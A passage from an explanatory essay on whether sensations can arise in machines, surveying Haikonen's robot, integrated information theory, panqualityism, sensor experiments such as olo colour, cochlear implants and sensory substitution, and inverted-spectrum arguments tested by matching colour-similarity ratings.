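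He added an argument from physiology. The brain is never in exactly the same state twice, and he held that every change in the brain changes what the person feels. That premise is doubtful. A functionalist, for example, can say that many slightly different brain states play the same role and feel exactly alike. The examples of the scale and the silence don't need the premise, and they still pose a problem for Titchener. If a note's quality depends on what came before it, nobody can work out how a melody feels by cataloguing its notes one by one and adding them up.

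James objects to treating sensations as separable, repeatable parts of consciousness. Someone could accept all his objections and still think that the whole changing stream is sensory, just as a river can be all water without having been assembled from drops.

### An engineer's version

Pentti Haikonen designs robots, and he has revived the view without Titchener's elements. Haikonen (2013), in *Consciousness and the Quest for Sentient Robots*, holds that being conscious is having reportable perception with qualia. A robot may therefore do everything that cognitive scientists study and still have, as he puts it, nobody inside. His argument runs roughly as follows:

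1. People don't perceive the activity of their neurons as neurons firing. Some of it appears to them as colours, sounds and pains, which seem to be out in the world or in the body, and most of it does not appear to them at all.
2. Introspection shows that everything that does appear consists of percepts with qualia.
3. Qualia are direct. Nobody has to learn what pain means, or work it out, before it hurts.
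4. A symbol is only a description, which something has to interpret.
5. So symbols cannot produce qualia, and since programs work by manipulating symbols, no program can make a machine conscious.
6. Hardware in which signals from the senses act directly might have qualia.

The second step seems to leave out thinking. People know what they are thinking, though they have no sense organs inside the brain to observe it. Haikonen answers that feedback loops return the results of thinking to the circuits for perception, where they become virtual percepts. A thought comes back as silent speech, and something imagined as a faint image. He says that people who couldn't hear their inner speech would not know what they thought. His account of thinking is much like Condillac's account of the statue, which remembers a rose by smelling it faintly, but Haikonen also describes the wiring that produces the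 faint copy.

Haikonen also argues against the view that qualia belong to living tissue. If biological activity were enough for experience, people should feel all of their brain's activity, but they feel very little of it. So the signals they do feel must be special in some way, and he thinks it is their connection with perception. This argument shows that living tissue is not sufficient for qualia. He needs further reasons to conclude that it is unnecessary, and he says only that it may not be necessary.

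### The robot that says "me hurt"

Haikonen built a robot, XCR-1, to try out this design. It has three wheels, two gripper hands and fewer than a thousand transistors, but no microprocessor or program. Its eyes are two light sensors behind lenses from disposable cameras, and they respond to targets that flash infrared light at different rates. Conductive foam on the grippers detects touch. A small earphone from a toy is bolted to the body to detect blows, and a sensor on top detects petting.

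Signals from these sensors go to electronic neurons that learn by association, much as Pavlov's dogs learned to connect a bell with food. When two signals arrive together, one can later set off the other. A teacher can therefore train the robot to avoid an object when the object isn't there, by saying its name and hitting the robot. The name sets off the visual signal that the object would normally cause, and the robot associates that signal with the blow. When it later sees the object, it steers away and says the object's name and the word "bad".

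The robot uses recorded English words to comment on what it is doing. Signals of movement, touch and blows all trigger the word "me", so when someone hits it, it may say "me hurt". The words are less impressive than they sound, because the wiring from the shock sensor explains them completely. They are still a little better than the recorded cry of the rubber sheet that detects cuts, because the robot also learns from the blow and changes its later behavior.

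Haikonen doesn't claim that XCR-1 is conscious. In a comment that Raúl Arrabales Moreno published on his website, he says that a machine of his design can perceive, introspect and report, but that the final test is whether it perceives the world through qualia, which needn't be like ours. He thought in 2013 that engineers could meet all the requirements with existing technology, and that the real hard problem of machine consciousness was money.

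### From direct to felt

A thermostat's response to heat is as direct as anything in XCR-1. Its metal strip operates the switch without storing the temperature as a number or looking up what the number means. If a direct response to heat were enough for a sensation, the thermostat would feel warmth.

Haikonen could answer that directness is only one requirement, and that a thermostat has no feedback loops, no self and no way of reporting anything. But in his own account, feedback makes thoughts available to introspection and cross-connections make reports possible, so he still needs directness to explain why there is anything felt to introspect or report. The human body poses a further problem, because sensors in the neck arteries respond to blood pressure and their signals adjust the heartbeat without any symbols, yet nobody feels these adjustments. Haikonen rejected biology as a sufficient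 condition because people don't feel most of what their brains do, and that is an equally good reason to reject directness as one.

The argument also seems to use "direct" in two senses. Pain is direct because the person who has it doesn't have to interpret anything, while a circuit is direct if it works without a code. Directness in the first sense is little evidence of directness in the second. People recognise a friend's face at once and can't observe the many steps their brains go through, so the face would look just as familiar if some of those steps used a code. So a state that needs no interpretation might still come from a process that uses symbols, which is roughly what Chrisley and Sloman expect of their robots with virtual machines.

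Direct sensing may explain meaning better than it explains qualia. In another article, Haikonen complains that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them, and he looks to "self-explanatory" sensory information for a solution. A signal that heat regularly causes can be about heat without anyone assigning it that meaning, as Dretske also thought, but the signal need not feel like warmth.

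The critical notice *Appearances can be deceiving* (2014) makes a more general complaint about Haikonen's book *Consciousness and Robot Sentience*. Haikonen says the crucial question is how a system's inner workings can appear to it as experience rather than as inner workings. The notice argues that his account doesn't answer this question, and that it is the wrong question.

Better behaviour would not show that a successor to XCR-1 had qualia either. In *The Pretty Hard Problem and Robot Consciousness*, Schubert (2025) imagines "sensory mimics", people who respond intelligently and successfully to sights or sounds without having the corresponding sensations. He treats them as weakened versions of zombies that could almost exist. If mimics are possible, an engineer who sees a robot avoid an object after being hit can tell that it detects the object and has learned from the blows, but not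 whether the blows hurt.

### All quality is structure

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, includes both Titchener's view that consciousness consists of felt qualities and James's view that an experience is not a collection of atoms. Grasso and colleagues count far more than colours and pains as qualities. On their view, the spread of space, the flow of time and the familiarity of a letter are also qualia, and need explaining as much as red does. They say that without the quality of space, colours would not be laid out side by side but would all be on top of one another, more like smells. Condillac's statue, which had only smells, likewise had no idea of extension.

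The theory begins with five properties that its proponents think every possible experience has: it exists for itself, is specific, is unified, has definite borders and has a structure. They then ask what a physical system must be like to have corresponding properties, defined in terms of causes and effects. According to the theory, the physical basis of consciousness is the part of the brain that best meets these conditions. It measures the amount of consciousness with a number, Φ (phi), which represents how far the system's causal powers exceed those of its separate parts.

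What an experience is like depends on how those powers are arranged. In principle, a researcher can identify the cause and effect of any group of neurons or other units. The cause is the set of units whose previous states the group's present state gives the most information about, and the effect is the set whose next states it does most to determine. A group whose cause and effect don't reduce to those of its parts makes a "causal distinction", and distinctions are related when their causes or effects overlap. The distinctions and relations together form a Φ-structure. The theory's central conjecture is that an experience, including all its qualities, *is* such a structure, with no further ingredient.

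Space is the example that Grasso and colleagues work out most fully. Someone reading a page sees each word in a place, and they call any such place, large or small, a spot. To see what gives spots their spatial feel, imagine a row of units, A to G, each connected to its neighbours in both directions. The theory attributes four features to spots, and groups of units in the row can have all of them:

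| Feature | What it contributes to the experience | In the row of units |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | A spot stays where it is and doesn't point to anything else. | The group CDE has both its cause and its effect in CDE. |
| Inclusion | A spot is a region, with smaller spots inside it and larger ones around it. | CDE contains CD and lies inside BCDEF. |
| Connection | Neighbouring spots have a definite distance between them. | CDE and EFG share E, which is a spot itself. |
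| Fusion | Space is continuous, without gaps. | CDE and EFG make up CDEFG, which covers both and nothing else. |

A flat grid of such units would give a two-dimensional space like the visual field, and the early visual areas of the cortex contain networks that look like grids. If influence ran only one way along the row, CDE might have its cause in DE and its effect in CD. The theory takes this asymmetry to be the feeling of time, in which each moment seems to slip from the present towards the recent past.

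The account leads to testable predictions. If experience depends on causal structure, changing the connections should change the experience, even if neural activity and behaviour stay comparable. For example, damage to the visual cortex can leave a blind patch in a person's vision. The theory predicts that the space around the patch will look warped, like cloth after a piece has been cut out and the edges sewn together. A group of researchers with rival theories is now testing this. A positive result would be good evidence that the connections matter to how space looks, but a theory that identified the look of space with what those connections do could also predict it.

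It is less clear that the four features explain why space feels extended. Regions on a paper map also contain one another, overlap and join up, but the map feels nothing. A defender of the theory can reply that the regions of a map do not affect one another in the right way. Then the four features explain how the parts of visual space fit together, while the causal powers have to explain why there is any feeling. But someone who finds zombies conceivable can conceive of those powers without the feeling.

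Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, agree that an identity between a feeling and a physical process will always look brute, meaning that nothing explains it, if theorists first describe the process in the terms of physics and then look for the feeling. They instead start with experience and look for causal structures that match it, which they think makes the identity intelligible, even intuitive. Starting with experience does make a good match more likely, but a good match doesn't show that the experience and the causal structure are the same thing.

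The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different objection in 2014. He argued that, according to the theory's own mathematics, a large enough grid of simple logic gates would be more conscious than a human being, even though it did nothing interesting. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, and compared its experience to that of someone staring at a blank wall. His answer is consistent with the theory, which uses grids to explain the experience of space. Most people will count this result against the theory, but they have no independent way to check whether the grid is conscious.

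Grasso and colleagues admit that colour, pitch and pain are harder for the theory to explain. Nobody can find parts in the redness of red by introspection, so there are no known parts to match with causes and effects. If the theory succeeds with space, time and objects, Grasso and colleagues propose to infer that red also has a structure, which they call a kernel, and to look for it in small groups of densely connected neurons. People's ratings of how similar colours are could guide the search. For now, Hendren and colleagues call the colour kernel a placeholder, and Grasso and colleagues call the account of such qualities a proof of concept. Calculating the full structure for a real piece of brain is far beyond present computers.

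Space is an encouraging start, but it is also the quality that most obviously consists of relations. Levine asked about the red of the apple, and Kripke asked about pain. A theory that succeeds with distances and regions may give little reason to expect that it will also succeed with red or pain.

Like Haikonen, proponents of integrated information theory don't think that running the right program makes a machine conscious. They think consciousness depends on how the machine's physical parts affect one another, so their reason, unlike his, doesn't involve symbols. On their view, two robots could behave identically at the stove, but only the one with the right kind of circuit structure would feel the heat.

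### Qualities inside matter

Some philosophers think qualities are what physics leaves out of its description of matter. As Hendren and colleagues explain, Bertrand Russell and Arthur Eddington argued in the 1920s that physics describes only how things are related. For example, physics describes an electron's charge as whatever makes it attract some particles and repel others, but not what charge is in itself. Russellian monism is the view that the intrinsic natures of physical things are either conscious qualities or something from which conscious qualities arise. Under integrated information theory, there is no such division between structure and quality, because a complete description of the structure leaves no quality out.

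One advantage of this view is that it explains why Mary could learn all of physics and not know what red is like, since her books described only relations. Another is that it allows feelings to have effects without any non-physical cause. If a feeling belongs to the intrinsic nature of a brain process, it is part of what makes the hand pull away from the stove. A zombie would then have the same physical relations as a person but lack the natures that underlie them.

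The simplest version, panpsychism, holds that even the smallest physical things have some very simple experience. Its main difficulty is the combination problem of explaining how tiny experiences could make up one person's experience. James stated the problem in 1890, in a chapter on what he called the mind-stuff theory. He imagined twelve men, each thinking hard about a different word of a twelve-word sentence. However closely the men stand together, none of them is conscious of the whole sentence. Likewise, he argued, a hundred feelings remain a hundred feelings, and if a feeling of the whole appears, it is a new, hundred-and-first feeling.

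A second difficulty is that physics describes only a few basic kinds of particle, and it's hard to see how so few natures could supply the tens of thousands of colours and sounds Titchener counted, as well as every smell. A panpsychist can hope that a few qualities blend, as three coloured lights do on a screen. But the lights produce yellow only because someone's visual system responds to the mixture, and the brain has no observer inside it to respond to a blend of qualities.

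Panqualityism, which Sam Coleman defends, holds that the basic qualities of matter exist without anyone experiencing them. On this view, there can be unfelt red, which becomes an experience when a suitably organised system is aware of it. The view is meant to avoid the problem of combining minds. Particles have no points of view, so panqualityists don't have to explain how many points of view merge into one. A sensor also doesn't have to produce qualities, because its material already has some. A panqualityist can say that the metal strip in a thermostat has qualities but that the thermostat isn't aware of them.

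Panqualityists still have to explain awareness. Coleman thinks it consists in how a system represents its own states, so that the right organisation makes an unfelt quality felt. Chalmers objects that we can conceive of all the qualities and all the organisation existing without anyone being aware of anything. If he is right, panqualityists can treat redness as part of nature but have not explained how anyone comes to see it. Someone who thinks awareness is only a causal role will be less troubled by this objection, but may then wonder why we need a hidden quality to explain warmth.

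## What happens to sensations when the sensors are changed

Panqualityists think the material of a sensor already has qualities. Whether or not they are right, researchers can find out what sensors contribute to people's sensations by altering or replacing the sensors and asking the subjects what changed.

### Chillies and mint

Nerve endings in the skin contain channels, proteins that open under certain conditions and let charged particles into the cell. One channel, TRPV1, opens at about 42 °C, where warmth starts to become painful. Sodium and calcium then flow in, the nerve cell fires and the person feels burning, according to *The distinctive role of menthol in pain and analgesia*. Capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, opens the same channel without any heat. The nerve cell fires as it would if something were scalding the mouth, so the person feels burning.

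Another channel, TRPM8, responds to cold. It opens below roughly 28 °C, according to *Transient receptor potential melastatin 8 (TRPM8) channels are involved in body temperature*, and menthol opens it too. Physiologists found in the 1950s that menthol makes cold-sensitive nerve fibres respond at warmer temperatures than usual. A mint can therefore make the mouth feel cool without cooling it. Three research groups later bred mice that lacked TRPM8, and *Mice left out in the cold* reports that these mice had marked deficits in their responses to cold.

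Someone who thinks that feeling heat is simply registering a high temperature has to explain why chillies burn. Dretske can say that the TRPV1 channel has the function of indicating heat, and that capsaicin makes it give a false reading. But TRPV1 also opens in response to acid, so its function might be the broader one of indicating things that damage tissue. If so, the burn of a chilli represents something other than temperature.

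### A grill of warm and cold bars

In the nineteenth century Thunberg and Alrutz independently discovered that warm and cold stimuli side by side on the skin can produce a burning pain. Researchers now usually produce this effect, the thermal grill illusion, with a row of alternating bars at about 20 °C and 40 °C. Neither temperature is painful alone. In *Supraspinal characterization of the thermal grill illusion with fMRI* (2014), Leung, Shukla and colleagues report that the combination briefly feels like a burning heat, which subjects match to 46 °C.

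Not everyone feels pain from such a grill. In *Sex differences in thermal detection and thermal pain threshold*, 136 young volunteers laid a palm on one. All of them felt warmth or heat in the middle of the hand, and nearly all also felt cold, mostly at the edges. Fifty-seven described the sensation as burning, but only 41 (30 of the 78 women and 11 of the 58 men) said it hurt.

A chemical in chillies opens the channel that normally detects painful heat. The thermal grill doesn't open this channel, because 40 °C is slightly too cool. *A Review on Various Topics on the Thermal Grill Illusion* (Shin and Chang, 2021) concludes that the burning comes from interactions above the spinal cord. So the brain can produce a burning sensation from signals that would normally lead to warmth and cold. The same grill can hurt one person and not another.

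### A colour called olo

A single colour sensor in the eye cannot identify a colour. The retina has three types of cone, called L, M and S, which respond most strongly to long, middle and short wavelengths. Each responds to a wide range of wavelengths, so a cone reacts the same way to a dim light it absorbs well and a bright light it absorbs badly. Later cells have to compare the responses of different types of cone to recover the colour. *It's not easy seeing green* describes experiments in which tiny flashes of a single wavelength changed colour as they landed on different parts of the retina.

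The range of wavelengths that M cones respond to lies between the L and S ranges, which together cover it completely, so any ordinary light that stimulates M cones also stimulates L or S cones. Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, tried to stimulate M cones alone. They mapped between one and two thousand cones in each subject's eye and identified the type of each. Then they filmed the retina in infrared light to follow its constant small movements, and aimed about a hundred thousand pulses of laser light per second at the chosen cones. The subject saw a small square, slightly less than twice as wide as the full moon, a little to one side of where they were looking.

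The researchers named the resulting colour "olo". To measure it, they asked subjects to turn dials until a second square, which alternated with the olo square, looked the same. Five subjects made 222 matches for olo and other colours. None could match olo with a light of a single wavelength until they had added white light to the olo square. Lights of a single wavelength are the most saturated, or least mixed with white, that ordinary vision allows. Because subjects had to dilute olo to match it with one of these lights, undiluted olo must be more saturated than any of them.

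Subjects called the color "teal", "green" or "blue-greenish". They all rated its saturation at 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for the closest single-wavelength lights. As a control, the researchers aimed each pulse two cones away from its target and kept the light otherwise the same. The square then took on the laser's ordinary color.

Three of the five subjects were co-authors, and the other two worked in one of the laboratories involved. The co-authors did not know which condition they were seeing, but they knew the purpose of the experiment. The experiment also isolated the M cones far from perfectly. Fong and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of the light absorbed by cones went to neighbours of the intended cone, so pure olo would be more extreme than anything their subjects saw.

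The vision scientist John Mollon admires the technique but disputes olo's novelty. In Gonville & Caius College's *Explaining the discovery of a 'new' colour* (2025), he says olo is a teal more saturated than people typically see in the normal world, rather than a new hue. He also doubts that nobody had seen it before. Cells in the retina send the brain ratios between the activity of different cones, and he thinks someone who stared at the complementary colour and then looked at a blue-green light might get an equally extreme ratio. Fong and colleagues mention similar methods but say the effects are too fleeting to measure precisely. Mollon considers it an open experimental question whether such a method could match olo.

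The experiment produced a pattern of signals in the subjects' visual systems that natural light never causes. They saw a colour, olo, that lies beyond the usual range but is not a new hue. Philip Ball thinks the researchers can fairly claim a novel colour, but adds that the brain interprets the strange signal in its usual terms, as a kind of green. The subjects could place olo on a colour chart before seeing it, as Mary could place red.

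### A third pigment

Another way to change colour vision is to give the eye a new type of sensor. Male squirrel monkeys have only two cone pigments and cannot distinguish certain blue-greens and reddish violets from grey. In *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates* (2009), Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues injected the eyes of two adult monkeys with a virus carrying the human gene for the missing L pigment. An estimated 15 to 36 per cent of the cones with M pigment then also began making L pigment.

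The monkeys had learned to find a patch of coloured dots among grey ones and touch it for juice. The dots varied in size and brightness, so the monkeys could not find the patch by brightness alone. During more than a year of testing before the treatment, neither monkey could reliably find the blue-green or red-violet patches. About twenty weeks after the injections, when the new pigment had become plentiful, both could. They still needed stronger colours than a female with three natural pigments, but the improvement lasted throughout the more than two years that Mancuso and colleagues followed them. Because the improvement appeared as soon as the pigment did, the researchers concluded that it had not required rewiring in the brain.

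Peli (2020), in *Testing Vision Is Not Testing For Vision*, doubts that the monkeys gained normal three-pigment colour vision. Following Cornelissen and Brenner, he says that the monkeys learned to tell red and green from grey, but that nobody tested whether they could tell red from green. Mancuso and colleagues report that the monkeys found blue-green dots on a red-violet background, which seems to answer this criticism. Peli also objects that a monkey could pass such a test by comparing treated parts of the retina with untreated parts. Drivers with red-green colour blindness can do something similar by fixing a strip of red filter to the top of their glasses. A red traffic light stays bright through the strip and a green one nearly disappears, but the driver's colour vision is no better.

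Even a perfect discrimination test would not show what the monkeys experience. Mancuso and colleagues say they cannot know whether the animals have new sensations of red and green. A monkey may see two new hues, or it may see its old blues and yellows in a new arrangement that makes the patch stand out.

### People who had seen only greys

Human patients can describe what they see. People with achromatopsia are born with cones that do not work. They see with their rods, the cells that other people use in dim light, so their vision is blurry and in shades of grey. Several teams have injected working copies of the faulty gene into patients' retinas.

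*A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia* (Farahbakhsh, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of four children aged 10 to 15 before and after treatment, and compares them with nine untreated patients and 28 people with normal sight. The test patterns were made from pairs of colours that affected the cones differently but the rods equally, so only someone with working cones could see them. Before treatment, none of the four children showed any sign of working cones. Six to fourteen months afterwards, two were much better at detecting the patterns, and brain scans showed signals from their cones in the visual cortex, arranged in the normal map of the visual field. The other two showed no such change.

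*Seeing color following gene augmentation therapy in achromatopsia* (2023) concerns four patients who each received gene therapy in one eye. They reported no dramatic change, and standard tests showed no colour vision. But they consistently said that red objects on dark backgrounds looked different, and on specially designed tests they could detect a coloured stimulus with the treated eye but not the other. They were slow to find the stimulus, especially among many other items, so the colour did not catch their attention as red does for most people.

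Drug Discovery News' *Restoring color vision with gene therapy* reports that one patient told the researcher McKyton that red looked as if it were "on a different level from the screen". People don't usually describe red this way. The patient may be having a sensation that ordinary colour words can't describe, or may be seeing a difference in depth or brightness. Either way, the description is some evidence that a new signal can change what things look like without giving a person the experience others have.

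The trials have mostly disappointed people who hoped for a cure. *Gene Therapy for Achromatopsia* reports that six of the 23 participants in one trial improved on measures of colour vision, with no consistent pattern of benefit. Farahbakhsh and colleagues suggest that adult brains may have become less able to use signals from cones. Unlike these patients, the treated monkeys had cones that had worked all their lives and brains that already compared signals from two types of cone.

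### What a cochlear implant sounds like

A cochlear implant replaces most of the ear's machinery. Kopsch, Plontke and Rahne (2025), in *Acoustic simulation of cochlear implant sound*, explain that a processor picks up sound, divides it into frequency bands, and sends pulses of current to 12 to 24 electrodes along the inside of the cochlea, the spiral organ of hearing. The pulses stimulate the auditory nerve directly.

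The place and rate of stimulation both affect the pitch that cochlear implant users hear. Electrodes near the base of the cochlea generally sound higher than those near its tip, and faster pulses from a single electrode also sound higher. *Place and Temporal Cues in Cochlear Implant Pitch and Melody Perception* reports that users can recognise melodies from rate alone between about 50 and 300 pulses per second. Above that range, most users find it harder to tell rates apart, even though the auditory nerve can follow at least 3,000 pulses per second (Bissmeyer, Hossain and Goldsworthy, 2020, *Perceptual learning of pitch provided by cochlear implant stimulation rate*). A difference in rate can therefore reach the nerve without being heard as a clear difference in pitch. Training helps users tell rates apart, which suggests that the limit lies partly in how the brain uses the signal.

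Some studies suggest that the pitch produced by the place of stimulation in the cochlea varies independently of the pitch produced by the rate of stimulation. If so, an engineer could raise one while lowering the other, and the resulting sensation would be difficult to describe on a single scale from low to high.

Most cochlear implant users can compare what they hear only with memories, but those with one good ear can compare it directly with normal hearing. In *Abnormal Pitch Perception Produced by Cochlear Implant Stimulation* (2014), Zeng, Tang and Lu asked three such people to match the pitch of each electrode with a pure tone in the hearing ear. The matches were one to two octaves lower than normal and covered about half the normal range. In *The Sound Sensation of Apical Electric Stimulation in Cochlear Implant Recipients* (2012), Lazard, Marozeau and McDermott let five users adjust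 other properties of the sound as well as its pitch. The best match for the electrode nearest the tip of the cochlea was on average a complex sound rather than a pure tone. For three of the five users it was inharmonic, meaning that its component frequencies were not spaced like those of a musical note.

In *Close approximations to the sound of a cochlear implant*, Dorman, Natale and colleagues (2024) had ten patients help alter speech recordings played to the good ear until they sounded like the implant. The patients rated the final versions between 9.5 and 10 out of 10 for similarity. Although all ten had electrode arrays of the same length and the same kind of signal processing, some needed a narrow range of frequencies with the differences between them smeared, while others needed a wide range and no smearing. The same design of device can evidently sound quite different to different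 people.

These recordings also bear on whether sensations are private, because anyone can play one and get an idea of what the implant sounds like to that patient, assuming the recording sounds much the same to both of them. Earlier simulations, which engineers made without such comparisons, scored only 1.7 and 2.9 out of 10, according to *A digital audio workstation approach for matching the sound quality of speech*. A patient could still be mistaken about how alike the two ears sound, but no longer has to rely on memories from years ago, as Dennett's coffee tasters did.

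A cochlear implant is an electronic sensor that gives people sensations of pitch, so a sensor does not have to be alive to help produce sensations. But the implant's signals must reach an auditory nerve and a living brain, and a theorist who thinks consciousness is biological can say that the brain does all the feeling.

### Seeing with the skin

In the 1960s the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues connected a television camera to 400 vibrating points in the back of a dentist's chair. Blind people sat in the chair and felt the camera's image as a coarse pattern of vibrations on their backs. After practice they could recognise objects such as a telephone or a cup. Those who controlled the camera came to notice objects in front of them rather than the vibrations. When someone zoomed the lens without warning, one user ducked as though something were flying at his face.

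Later devices use other senses. The BrainPort turns a camera's image into a pattern of tingles on the tongue. The vOICe, which the engineer Peter Meijer designed, scans each image from left to right and turns it into sound. Higher points in the image have a higher pitch, and brighter points are louder.

People disagree about what experienced users are doing. On O'Regan's sensorimotor view, they could come to see. Block thinks they perceive objects in space through sensations of touch. Others, including Ophelia Deroy and Malika Auvray, compare the skill to reading. A fluent reader goes straight from the letters to the story, but reading has to be learned and depends on senses the reader already has.

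The users' ducking is evidence that they perceive things at a distance. It is weaker evidence that they see, because a person can also feel the kerb at the end of a cane. The strongest reports of seeing come from people who lost their sight late. At least one long-term user of the vOICe, who could see as a child and young adult, says its sounds give her visual experiences. She may be right, but her brain could be adding images from memory, much as a reader pictures a face from a description.

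A 2006 experiment supports the view that blind people who use a tongue device have sensations of touch rather than sight. Ron Kupers, Maurice Ptito and their colleagues trained blind people to use the device, then applied magnetic pulses to their visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles vision in sighted people. Some subjects felt tingling on the tongue. Their visual cortex seems to have started processing touch without making it feel visual. The result also suggests that the quality of a sensation depends on more than where in the cortex the activity occurs.

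Peli thinks nobody yet knows whether these devices lead to visual perception, and that the usual tests cannot show it. In a trial of the BrainPort, blind users trained on ten printed words, and most failed to reach the goal of naming at least six. Peli points out that success would have proved little, because users could have told the words apart by their length and by where letters such as "d" and "g" extended above or below the line. He and his colleagues trained sighted people on the same words with almost everything except these outlines removed. By the end of training, the sighted people named 97.5 per cent of the words correctly, but when 50 new words with similar outlines were mixed in, they recognised only 24 per cent of the new ones.

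Retinal implants, which stimulate the retina with electric current, raise the same doubt in a weaker form. They make people see spots of light, but a device can stimulate the visual system itself and still not supply ordinary sight. Sixteen people who used two such implants described the result as "fundamentally, qualitatively different than natural vision", and Peli notes that this did not change with time.

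### Sensations without sensors

People see colours and hear voices in dreams with their eyes shut and the room silent. Surgeons can produce simpler sensations. From the 1930s, Wilder Penfield operated on awake epilepsy patients and touched the surface of the brain with an electrode to find out what each part did. Depending on where he placed it, patients reported tingling in a hand, flashes of colour or, more rarely, a piece of music.

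In 1968 Giles Brindley and Walpole Lewin reported implanting 80 electrodes over the visual cortex of a 52-year-old woman who had gone blind. When they stimulated a single electrode, she typically saw a small spot of white light, and the spot moved when she moved her eyes. Her eyes supplied no signal, so a sensation of light can occur without a light sensor working at the time.

Sensations may require a working sensor earlier in life. People who lose their sight as adults often continue to see in their dreams for years, whereas people blind from birth usually describe dreams of sounds, touch and movement. The woman with the electrodes had also once been able to see. These cases leave open whether a brain that had never received signals from any sense could have sensations.

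They also fit several theories. Identity theorists expect the right brain activity to be enough to produce a sensation, whatever causes it. Functionalists can say that the electrode puts the brain into a state that light normally causes, and Dretske can say that the state still has its old function and so represents a light that isn't there. The case is hardest for O'Regan to explain, because the woman was not interacting with any light. He could say that her brain expected the spot to behave as lights do when the eyes move, and that this expectation remained from the years when she could see.

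### Starting from nothing

Everyone in these experiments was already conscious. The experiments show that changing the sensors can change a conscious person's sensations, but they don't show that engineers could produce sensations in a machine by fitting it with the same sensors.

A child born deaf who receives a cochlear implant comes closest to an exception. The child may hear for the first time, gaining a new kind of sensation from a manufactured sensor. But the child could already see and feel, and had a brain with regions that normally serve hearing. To show that a sensor can start sensation, someone would have to connect it to a system that had never felt anything, like Condillac's statue before it smelled the rose, and then find out whether the system felt something. A report or a flinch would not settle this, since Haikonen's robot can already produce both.

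A fertilised egg presumably feels nothing, and a person's first sensation occurs at some stage before or after birth, so a system without sensations can develop into one that has them. But the nerve endings, the brain and the connections between them all grow over the same months, so we cannot tell from this whether the sensors started the first sensation or only supplied input to a brain that was ready to feel.

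## Whether patterns of similarity fix what a sensation is like

The people who saw olo could place it on a colour chart because colours resemble one another in an orderly way. Orange looks like both red and yellow, while no ordinary colour looks like both red and green. Structuralists about experience hold that red looks the way it does because of how it resembles and differs from everything else a person can experience. Infobae's *Nuevas técnicas permiten analizar la estructura de las experiencias conscientes* (2026), which relays a New Scientist report, quotes the philosopher Holger Lyre as saying that each experience depends on all the others.

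Their opponents think someone could know all these relations and still not know how red looks. Mary learned in her black and white room which colours resemble which, yet she seems to learn something when she sees the rose. The two sides also disagree about whether an inverted spectrum is possible. If relations fix what a sensation is like, two people whose colour experiences stand in all the same relations cannot have red and green swapped.

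### Four colours

Suppose Carla can see only four colours. She rates how different each pair looks, and her ratings fit the corners of a square, with red opposite green and blue opposite yellow. Neighbouring corners are 1 apart and opposite corners about 1.4. Dan has the same four colour experiences, but with red and green exchanged. When he compares a tomato with a lemon, the tomato looks to him the way green things look to Carla. Green and red are both 1 away from yellow, so his rating matches hers. The same is true of every other pair, so their ratings cannot reveal the exchange.

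Now suppose that red and yellow are only 0.8 apart. Carla rates the lemon 0.8 from the tomato and 1 from the grass, but Dan rates it 1 from the tomato and 0.8 from the grass. Anyone who compares their answers can see that something differs.

One uneven side doesn't reveal every exchange, though. If Dan's experiences of red and yellow were exchanged, and those of green and blue were too, all six of his ratings would match Carla's again. Moving green and yellow to 0.9 apart reveals that double exchange too, and then no reshuffling of the four colours preserves every distance. So ratings can rule out an exchange only if the distances between the colours are uneven in the right places.

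### Uneven colours and a staircase of notes

In *Color for Philosophers* (1988), C. L. Hardin used several irregularities in human colours to argue against the inverted spectrum. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue. Blue still looks blue when darkened, but yellow turns olive and orange turns brown. Someone whose blue and yellow were exchanged would therefore have trouble agreeing with other people about which things are light and which are dark.

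In 1999 the psychologist Stephen Palmer examined which exchanges of colour experience are consistent with such facts. Red and green are better candidates than blue and yellow, because a vivid red and a vivid green are closer in lightness. But English has common words for orange, between red and yellow, and for purple, between red and blue, and no equally basic words for mixtures of green with yellow or blue. If these words mark colours that look distinctive, someone with red and green exchanged should find yellow-green and blue-green distinctive instead of orange and purple. Palmer also argued that behaviour can reveal only how a person's experiences are related to each other.

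Similarities between pitches are more regular than similarities between colours. Two notes an octave apart sound alike in a way that two notes slightly less than an octave apart do not, so a straight line from low to high leaves out part of how notes resemble one another. The psychologist Roger Shepard instead represented pitch as an upright helix that makes one full turn per octave, so that every C lies directly above the C an octave lower.

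If every note sounded to Dan the way the note a semitone higher sounds to Carla, the distances between notes on the pitch helix would stay the same, except at the ends of the range of hearing. Swapping high notes for low ones would also preserve the distances, because a helix has the same shape upside down. A structuralist has to look for an asymmetry elsewhere, perhaps in the fact that two low notes played close together sound muddier than two high ones.

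Similarity ratings could easily miss a uniform shift in sensation, as cochlear implants show. Some users with one good ear could tell that the implant's notes sounded too low by comparing them with what the good ear heard. If they had compared the implant's notes only with one another, they would not have noticed a uniform shift.

### Matching colours without labels

Researchers have usually compared two people's colour ratings by checking whether the same pairs of colours get similar scores. This assumes that one person's red corresponds to the other's, which is the point in dispute. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, therefore looked for the best match between two sets of ratings without using the colour labels.

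The researchers used 93 colours, which make 4,371 pairs, including each colour paired with itself. The volunteers were 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who said they were colour-blind and whose answers to an online test agreed with this. Each person rated at most 162 pairs, too few to estimate the distances between all the colours for that person, so the researchers pooled the ratings from groups of 128 people and estimated a table of distances for each group.

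The matching method, Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, looks for the match that makes this sum as small as possible:

> ∑ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Dᵢⱼ is the distance between colours *i* and *j* in the first group's table, and D′ₖₗ is the distance between colours *k* and *l* in the second group's. Γᵢₖ is the weight with which the match pairs *i* with *k*. The sum is small when the distances between colours in one table are close to the distances between their matches in the other.

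In the four-colour example with red and yellow 0.8 apart, matching each colour with itself gives an error of zero. Exchanging red and green gives an error of 0.08, counting each pair once at full weight, because two pairs are off by 0.2 and the square of 0.2 is 0.04. On the even square, both matches have an error of zero, so the method could not choose between them. With 93 colours, there are too many possible matches to try them all, and the search can settle on one that is better than similar matches but may not be the best overall. The researchers ran the search 200 times for each comparison and kept the best result.

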